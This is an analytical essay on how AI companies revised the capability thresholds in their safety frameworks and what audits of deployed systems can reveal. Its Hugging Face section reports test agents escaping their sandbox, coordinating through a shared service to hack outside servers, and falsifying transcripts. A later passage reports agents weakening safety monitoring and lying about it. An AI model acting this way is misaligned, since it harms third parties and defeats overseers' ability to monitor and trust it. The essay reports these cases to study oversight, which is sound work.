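The table sorts the main changes by kind. A clarification restates a threshold and is meant to leave it where it was. After a demotion, the company still watches for a danger but no longer ties the old safeguards to it. A removal drops the danger from the framework. A change of response keeps the threshold but alters what the company must do when a model reaches it. A model counts as close to a threshold if the company had publicly said it was hard to rule out that the model had reached it, or applied the matching safeguards within weeks.

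| Version | Change | Kind | Model known to be close? | Effect on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomous replication no longer triggers level 3 safeguards | Demotion | Not stated | Looser |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Threshold for AI research | New threshold | Not stated | Tighter |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | AI research threshold divided in two | Split | Not stated | Graded by level |
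| Anthropic 2.1 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | New threshold | Not stated | Tighter |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders left out of level 3 security | Change of response | Yes | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | AI research thresholds combined at the higher level | Merger | Yes | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Nuclear and radiological weapons dropped | Removal | Not stated | Looser |
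| Anthropic 3.0 | Threshold for sabotage by AI systems | New threshold | Not stated | Tighter |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Strongest safeguards become advice to the industry | Change of response | Expected within two years | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded | Clarification | Not stated | Mixed |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new weapons rewritten | Clarification | Not stated | Mixed |
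| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again | Clarification | Not stated | Looser |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Four risk levels cut to two | Merger | Not stated | Little change |
| OpenAI 2 | Persuasion taken out | Removal | Not stated | Looser |
| OpenAI 2 | Replication and nuclear weapons become research categories | Demotion | Not stated | Looser |
| OpenAI 2 | Safeguards may fall if a rival is careless | Change of response | Not stated | Looser, with conditions |
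| Google DeepMind 2, February 2025 | Security level recommended for each critical level | Change of response | Not stated | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | Critical level for harmful manipulation | New threshold | Not stated | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels | New threshold | Not stated | Tighter |

Nine of these 19 changes loosened a company's duties and six tightened them. The totals mean little by themselves, since someone else could divide the changes differently, and Anthropic accounts for most of the rows partly because it keeps a detailed public log. It is more telling that five of the six tightenings were new thresholds, which usually require little of a company until a model gets near them. Both changes made when a model was known to be near the threshold were loosenings. Two cases are very few, but a company has the most to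 gain from a revision in cases like these.

The companies gave reasons for most of these changes and published data for almost none.

### Anthropic before version 3

Anthropic's first policy treated autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, as a trigger for level 3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, which it later defined as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Once a model reached the checkpoint, the company had to begin testing for more dangerous research abilities, but the level 3 security standard changed from a requirement to something it would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)". Anthropic explained that it no longer thought such abilities called for level 3. That may be right, but its log doesn't include the analysis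 behind that conclusion.

The same revision introduced an AI research threshold, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the entry-level researcher threshold that Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4.6. It required level 3 security and a written "affirmative case" about the model's risks. The higher one, AI R&D-5, covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress and required at least level 4 security, which was meant to stop thieves working for a state.

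In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed a model at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because, it said, thresholds do not naturally come grouped in levels. This is a fair point, but Anthropic activated level 3 two months later, and the old promise would have required it to have tests for level 4 ready by then.

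The revision of 14 May 2025 was smaller and came even closer to when Anthropic applied the standard. Level 3 security was supposed to protect a model from theft, and the only insiders Anthropic had excluded from that requirement were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, by which Anthropic meant people who have or can request access to the systems that process a model's weights. Later that month, Anthropic declared that Claude Opus 4 had level 3 protection.

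Anthropic argued that a few disloyal employees add little to the risk at this level, because the danger comes from large numbers of amateurs getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. The argument is plausible for amateurs with biological weapons, but there is also evidence that the old standard was out of reach. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and later led the rewriting of its policy, discussed the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay written in a personal capacity. He wrote that some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing a model, which he thought would have been unrealistic in the time available. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because of its argument, the approaching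 deadline, or both.

### Three versions of one threshold in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic merged the two AI research levels it had separated eleven months earlier. A model would now cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had already been using this test for the higher level, so the merger in effect removed the lower one. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher no longer crossed any AI research threshold, and Anthropic no longer had to write an affirmative case.

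The timing invites suspicion. On 10 February Anthropic had written that confidently ruling out the lower level was "becoming increasingly difficult". Fourteen days later there was no lower level to rule out. On the other hand, this level was not expensive to cross, since Anthropic had already done for Claude Opus 4.6 most of what it required. A company trying to escape a heavy burden would have gone after the higher level, whose definition survived. (Its required safeguards did not, as the discussion of version 3.0 below explains.)

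Readers soon noticed that the new wording was ambiguous. It could refer to doubling the pace of AI progress or only to doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In April Anthropic chose the first reading. It also added that the threshold would be crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the policy's log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

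One of those changes caused the next revision. In April, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with the pace it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". To meet the July threshold, progress had to be twice as fast as that expected pace and twice as fast as the best sustained pace Anthropic had seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

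Suppose progress on some index used to run at 10 points a year. Because the easy discoveries have been made, it would now be 5 without AI tools, but with them it is still 10. Under the April wording, this counts as doubling, because progress is compared with what it would be without AI tools. A model could therefore cross the threshold even though progress is visibly no faster than before. Under the July wording, progress would have to reach 20, and the natural reading of the February wording also required about 20. The July revision therefore mostly undid an effect of the April revision that Anthropic says it never intended.

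Anthropic also made a less prominent change in July. The April threshold required only that the trend "could lead" to further acceleration, but now the trend must seem "likely to lead" to it. This makes the threshold harder to cross whatever the baseline.

Anthropic's reason is a good one if the aim is to catch runaway self-improvement, since a steady trend may simply continue. But if progress in the same example rose to 19, AI would account for 14 of the 19 points, and progress would be nearly four times what people could manage alone, yet no model would have crossed the threshold by the test of speed. Anthropic warns in its advice for this threshold that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, whether or not the work is speeding up. The separate threshold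 for sabotage, added in February, covers some of the danger, but Anthropic's plan at that threshold is mainly to describe the risk in its reports.

### The threshold for new weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold for weapons has changed almost as much, with less explanation. In 2025 it covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. In February 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In May Anthropic replaced this with the current test, which asks whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and lowered the required harm to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The only reason it published was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

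The table lists this as a clarification, but Anthropic reduced the severity of harm required and increased the amount of help a model must provide. A model that could help design a pathogen about as bad as COVID-19 would have fallen short of the February threshold but might cross the May one. A model that halved the time an expert team needed, without replacing anyone on it, would arguably have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the current one. Whether the threshold became stricter overall therefore depends on which kind of model arrives first.

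In February, Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for known weapons to those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This has had no practical effect so far, because Anthropic has promised to keep its level 3 protections. In the same revision, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds and dropped hacking, which it had been assessing without a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund observed that Anthropic did not explain these removals. They guessed that it now considered such risks unlikely to reach catastrophic scale.

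### OpenAI's one revision

OpenAI's first framework had four levels of risk, from low to critical. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* reduced them to High and Critical, the two that carry specific duties. This mostly simplified the framework, and the changes to which dangers could reach either level were more important.

Persuasion was the most prominent category that OpenAI dropped from its framework. Under the first version, a model reached Critical if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a *Fortune* article, that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address persuasion by other means, such as its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations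 of influence operations.

OpenAI justified removing persuasion by saying that it did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society as a whole must respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI's case is also weaker because it adopted the criteria in the same revision. One of them requires a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, and political manipulation tends to be gradual. A company that uses new criteria to remove an existing category should publicly justify those criteria.

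OpenAI has since returned to harmful manipulation in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on legal obligations that it published in May 2026. The document has a section on the risk, but OpenAI has no High or Critical level for manipulation that would trigger safeguards.

The same revision moved autonomous replication, along with nuclear and radiological weapons, into the research categories, which have no High or Critical levels. Two leading companies had now demoted autonomous replication within six months of each other. Both may have learned the same thing about the danger, or the second may have found it easier to demote the category after the first had done so. Neither published enough to show which explanation is right.

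#### The clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

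The clause is well reasoned for misuse. Out of 100 would-be attackers, OpenAI's filters might stop 90. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no filters, and 80 of those 90 people switch to it, OpenAI's filters prevent only 10 attacks. The filters cost as much as before but prevent a ninth as many attacks, so by the formula for deciding when safeguards are worth their cost, the probability of danger that justifies them is nine times higher.

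The reasoning does not apply to the danger that a model might itself cause harm. A rival's poorly safeguarded system does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to commit sabotage, and two poorly controlled models are more dangerous than one. The clause, as OpenAI announced it, does not treat this danger separately. Its "more protective" standard is also easy to meet when the rival has no safeguards.

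OpenAI itself judges whether it has met three of these conditions, but outsiders can check whether it has made a public announcement. That makes the announcement the most useful of the four, since a company may hesitate to say publicly that it is weakening its safeguards because another company has.

#### The rewrite prompted by Astra

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach Critical as recent signs of growing risk. The same day, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting its framework. When OpenAI confirmed two weeks later that Astra was at Critical, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

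The one advantage of the delay is that OpenAI judged and released Astra under a definition it had written sixteen months earlier, before it had any such model to sell. But it also means the company has been operating a Critical model under a text it thought inadequate enough to rewrite.

### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. In the second version, published in February 2025, it recommended a security level for each critical capability level. In the third, published that September, it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. Because the two companies were looking at much the same technology and research, their disagreement is good evidence that which dangers get a threshold still depends heavily on the company setting it.

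Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. Adding a lower level increases a company's duties as long as the level above it stays the same. But Google DeepMind had also "sharpened" its critical levels in 2025. If this narrowed what counts as critical, the Tracked levels may partly cover capabilities that the critical levels used to cover. Still, it is unusual for a company to add a threshold that fairly ordinary models might reach, rather than one for models that do not exist yet.

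### From commitments to recommendations

The most disputed revision is version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, dated 24 February 2026. The previous version required Anthropic to restrict a model and stop developing stronger ones if it could not put the required safeguards in place. For a model that needed level 3 protection, Anthropic would first try stopgap measures. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, and pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

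Anthropic dropped these rules in version 3.0. For each threshold, it now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plan includes keeping level 3 protections against biological and chemical weapons. Its advice to the industry includes security against theft by states, which the higher thresholds used to require, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" that advice unilaterally. Anthropic gave up a promise about future models, but Williams and Freund point out that it did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

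Anthropic must still delay in some cases. If it has a model over the AI research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it must match those safeguards, delaying if necessary. Both duties require evidence about what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether either duty applies.

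#### How the exception became the rule

Anthropic has broadened the circumstances in which it can loosen its own restrictions. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

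Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had a footnote, similar to OpenAI's clause, that let the company lower its strong default safeguards if rivals were careless. Version 3.0 in effect moved that footnote into the main text. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and must raise them if rivals are careful or far behind. It also added a requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

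#### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its case to them is weak when it is unsure whether a threshold has been crossed.

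The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might not be able to achieve the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

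### Do thresholds move when they become costly?

Critics replied that a promise is worth little if it lasts only until it becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the commitments Anthropic had abandoned included its promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the link between a capability and a pause, and that some had relied on that link when making career decisions.

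The commenters also pointed out that a company that can rewrite its policy at will has only committed to pause if a model reaches some capability and its leaders still think a pause is a good idea. This is true of every voluntary framework, but few companies publicize it. Anthropic had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which sounds firmer than a statement of current intentions.

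Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. The hope was that companies would work hard on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards, that regulators could borrow what worked, and that people would come to agree about the risks. METR's original proposal had an escape clause. Karnofsky also asks critics who feel betrayed to specify who promised what to whom, and says he has seen few such details.

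#### The argument from honesty

He also argues that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one, it would have had to pause or slow down by itself, perhaps for years, which he thinks would have brought the public little benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He says he felt this pressure, but does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Williams and Freund accept that this incentive existed.

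The arithmetic from the earlier example supports this argument. A safeguard such as a filter, which costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, is worth using when the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. A long pause that costs 50 to prevent the same loss is worth it only above 50 per cent. If the company's experts put the chance at 20 per cent, they would want the filter but not the pause. But a framework with a single threshold and a single response lets them report only whether the model has crossed the threshold, so anyone who thinks the pause would be a mistake has a reason to report that it has not.

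Karnofsky's solution is to separate the assessment of risk from the decision to go ahead. In its new Risk Reports, published every three to six months, Anthropic is supposed to state the risk as it sees it and then explain whether the benefits justify going ahead. The company should find it easier to admit a high risk when there is no penalty for doing so.

The record only partly supports this account. The clearest publicly known sign of skewed judgement is the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic went back only to the employees whose answers implied more risk. But that survey concerned the lower AI research level, and declaring it crossed would have required very little of the company, so any pressure in that case did not come mainly from the prospect of a demanding response. Meanwhile, Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards without proof that it needed them, and OpenAI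 declared Astra Critical when it had test results it could have cited for High. Both companies already had suitable safeguards or could build them quickly. This fits Karnofsky's view that a threshold works best when the response to it is ambitious but achievable. Thresholds may therefore work worst for the dangers that matter most, where nobody yet has an adequate response.

A framework could also remove the pressure without dropping the response, by attaching less demanding measures to lower probabilities and keeping the pause for higher ones, or by having someone outside the company make the determination. Williams and Freund suggest modest duties that Anthropic could have accepted whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability.

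#### Why not wait?

Anthropic could have kept the old policy until a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, and then openly used its escape clause. Karnofsky thought this would not have been obviously wrong, but decided against it, partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans. He also doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone, since the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous, and he thought other companies would learn that such promises can be dropped as soon as they become burdensome. He thought an early revision, made on principle, would send a better message.

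Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it formally but use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that it contributed little to the risk even when that was false. Williams and Freund prefer the third, though their first reaction to the revision was "rather negative" and they still think it makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They worry less than others do because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

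This is a sensible ranking if a pause was never going to happen. But a promise to pause can do some good even if the company will probably break it, because the public would notice. Williams and Freund grant that the reaction would not be the same if Anthropic judged the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified going ahead. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. If the problem is competition, they argue, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Karnofsky agrees that voluntary action has limits, saying "We can't leave this up to the companies".

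The charge that thresholds move when they become burdensome is therefore largely correct about version 3.0, and Anthropic hardly denies it. Anthropic argues that the burden was a good reason to move them. That argument is stronger for protection against the most capable states, which no company can currently provide, than for the affirmative case, which Anthropic was already close to providing when it dropped the requirement.

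Much now depends on Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which has replaced the old commitments with public goals that the company can change, though it says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. By 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, it had met two of these goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which will be a better test because starting a project is much easier than getting it to work.

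## What audits of deployed systems can show about a threshold

Companies have revised their thresholds mostly based on arguments. Once people are using a model, auditors can also compare the record of what it did with what the developer expected. However, few auditors have this job, and a record without incidents is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Following a rule and testing it

A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a company followed its framework as written, while a threshold review assesses whether the threshold is set at the right level. A company that set a threshold far too high could pass a compliance audit every year by testing every model on time and filing every report, without ever adding a safeguard.

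About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether the company kept to the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved each Risk Report, and that at least 200 employees received it unredacted. The auditor would have no reason to ask whether a doubling in the pace of AI progress is the right threshold for concern about automated research.

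Compliance audits are still worth having. If a company skipped its tests or ran them late, nobody can learn much from its record about whether the threshold was right. Outsiders can also judge whether a company followed its procedure more easily than whether the threshold was right. But readers may mistake a clean compliance audit for evidence that the models are safe.

When Anthropic starts using a powerful new model internally between two Risk Reports, it must discuss in the next report whether that decision still seems reasonable in light of new information. This review is close to a deployment audit, though the company is judging its own decision.

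### From a prediction to a finding

A deployment audit examines a system in real use and compares what happened with what the developer predicted. Before release, the developer has to write down a prediction specific enough to turn out wrong. "We judge the risk to be low" is too vague. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores 40 or more on a hacking test. Its new model scores 35, so the developer releases it without them. The developer predicts that the model, working as an agent, will break into a system without permission in fewer than one run in 10,000, and records which tools and protections the prediction assumes.

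The auditor then gathers logs of what the agents did, alerts from monitoring systems, and reports from staff, customers and anyone the model has harmed. These should cover use inside the company, where staff may work with a model for months before customers see it and often with fewer protections. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. (Apollo tests models for deception and similar behaviour.)

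The developer predicted at most 20 break-ins in 200,000 runs, and the auditor finds 60. That is far too many to be due to chance, but the count alone doesn't show that the threshold is wrong. The auditor also has to read the incidents to find out why there were so many. The test may have understated the model's ability, in which case the developer needs a better indicator. The score may have been accurate, but a model that scores 35 may be more dangerous than anyone thought, in which case the threshold should be lowered. Or an engineer may have switched off a protection that the developer had assumed would be on, and then neither the indicator nor the threshold needs to change.

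Finally, the auditor sends the finding to whoever is responsible for the threshold. This step is easy to miss because a report of a break-in naturally goes to the security team, who will fix the vulnerability and move on.

### What an uneventful record proves

Suppose each use of a model has the same small chance *p* of causing some harm, and that the uses are independent. The chance of getting through *n* uses without any harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that an uneventful record leaves reasonably open, set this chance at 5 per cent:

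(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and the right-hand side is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty.

An auditor can count only the harms that somebody detects. If people detect a share *d* of them, the chance that a given use produces a detected harm is *pd*, and the same steps lead to

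*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*).

After a million uses with no recorded harm and perfect detection, the bound is 3 harms per million. If only a tenth of harms are detected (*d* = 0.1), the bound rises to 30 per million, or about one in 33,000. If the model caused 30 harms in those million uses, three would be detected on average, but about one time in twenty none would be.

Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. A rate of 30 per million may be tolerable for bad advice about a recipe, but a clean record is nearly useless as evidence about the catastrophes that most capability thresholds address. The earlier invented example allowed a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of an attack that kills thousands. People would notice such an attack, but by the same formula, a country would need 30,000 years without one to show from the record alone that the yearly chance was below one in 10,000. Auditors therefore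 have to look at more common events that can precede a catastrophe, such as blocked requests, near misses and attackers who complete one of several stages.

The assumption of independence also fails in practice. Thousands of users may copy the same trick for getting around a filter, and agents may work together. If a million uses fall into 1,000 groups whose members succeed or fail together, the effective *n* is 1,000. With *d* at 0.1, the bound is 3 groups in every 100.

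The count also has to restart when the developer changes the model or its protections. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

The value of *d* is usually a guess. An auditor can improve the estimate by planting known cases in the logs and counting how many the monitors catch, but this works only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

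### How safeguards hide a capability

Most records come from models with their safeguards switched on, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model could do without them. Suppose filters stop 99 of every 100 harmful uses. The rate without filters is then 100 times the rate with them, so an upper bound of 30 per million becomes 3,000 per million, or 0.3 per cent. An auditor would expect to see little or no recorded harm from a harmless model, but also from a dangerous one with good filters. If a company took such a record as proof that its threshold was too low and removed the filters, it might be removing what had prevented the harm.

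OpenAI has measured an effect of about this size. After the July 2026 break-in, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the computer systems around it during a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. Logs of ordinary ChatGPT use would therefore have given very little warning of what the same model might do without that software and those instructions.

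An auditor can partly overcome this problem by studying the attempts that safeguards blocked, which show how many people tried and what they asked for, but not whether the model's help would have worked. To find that out, someone has to run the model without its usual safeguards in a sealed environment, and in July the containment failed.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, as is normal in such tests. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software and send internet requests through it. They used this access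 to break into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for a way to cheat because they had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

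METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercise was scored, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions. The attack was pointless on either account. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, and although they believed that a grader would check how they had obtained them, OpenAI's grader did not.

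#### Prediction and outcome

The forecasts of capability held up fairly well. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led it to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like this, which used at least three previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI's hacking thresholds describe what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do, so even a perfectly placed threshold would not have shown whether a model would choose to carry out such an attack merely to cheat on a test.

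The incident raises doubts about how OpenAI applied its thresholds. An internal research model did most of the damage in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale that OpenAI had rated High, played a smaller part. The agents came uncomfortably close to Critical, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. A threshold review would have to decide whether they reached it, since Hugging Face may not have been a hardened target and one episode may not be enough to establish a capability.

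Reviewers would also have to decide whether OpenAI should rate a single agent or a group of agents working together. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. A company that tests a model one agent at a time may therefore rate it below a threshold that a thousand copies could cross together.

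#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI did not change any High or Critical threshold as a result. It tightened its safeguards and said it would extend its framework. But one of the new safeguards in effect adds a new threshold. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule is sensible and easy to apply, since OpenAI can compare any new model with Sol. However, it is not part of the published framework, so the framework's procedure for making changes may not cover it.

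In its first disclosure in July, OpenAI promised to take the completed review to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversee the thresholds. But OpenAI based its September rating of Astra as Critical on tests of that model, not on the break-in.

#### How much the record missed

The case also shows how low *d* can be. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. In late May a team inside OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. An auditor who read OpenAI's incident reports at the end of June would probably have found nothing wrong.

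The logs were not fully reliable. The agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, in which an agent had made one command look like another. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but auditors of AI agents depend on such transcripts.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, though it is easier to catch an incident one has already studied than an unfamiliar one.

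### OpenAI's other published cases

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News.

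Published cases can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. They reveal much less about how often failures happen, because OpenAI chooses which cases to list and gives no total to compare the 19 cases with. A shorter list next year could mean that the agents behave better or that more of them have weakened the monitoring. The cases are not known to have led OpenAI to move any High or Critical threshold.

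### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has a longer record of compulsory audits for a different kind of AI. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions have had to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. People often compare the results with the four-fifths rule from federal employment guidelines, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

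The most important threshold determines which tools the law covers. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly. An employer that gives a tool's score some weight, but no more than it gives an interview, can conclude that it needs no audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may have decided that its tool isn't covered, and it doesn't have to explain that decision.

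In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced the law. The city had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real, the city had detected about 6 per cent of them, so the value of 0.1 for *d* in the worked example was not especially pessimistic.

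Neither study is known to have led the city to change its definition or introduce a pass mark. Both were mainly about compliance, and they give good reason to think that the law reaches few employers. Testing whether the coverage threshold is in the right place would require examining the tools that fall outside it, which employers do not have to disclose.

### How deep an auditor can look

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, which the paper treats as the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole organisation. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends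 the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and considers the top two not yet feasible.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. Their account of what current methods cannot do is more believable because it goes against that interest.

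The auditors Brundage and colleagues describe would mostly check a company against its own policies, the law and industry practice, and so would take the company's thresholds as given. But Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors be able to choose their own measurements and criteria instead of only validating the company's. An auditor with that freedom could discover that the company's indicator misses the danger, which an audit limited to the company's criteria would probably fail to reveal.

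The arrangements that companies had made by late 2026 vary a good deal.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | What the company can withhold | Bearing on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
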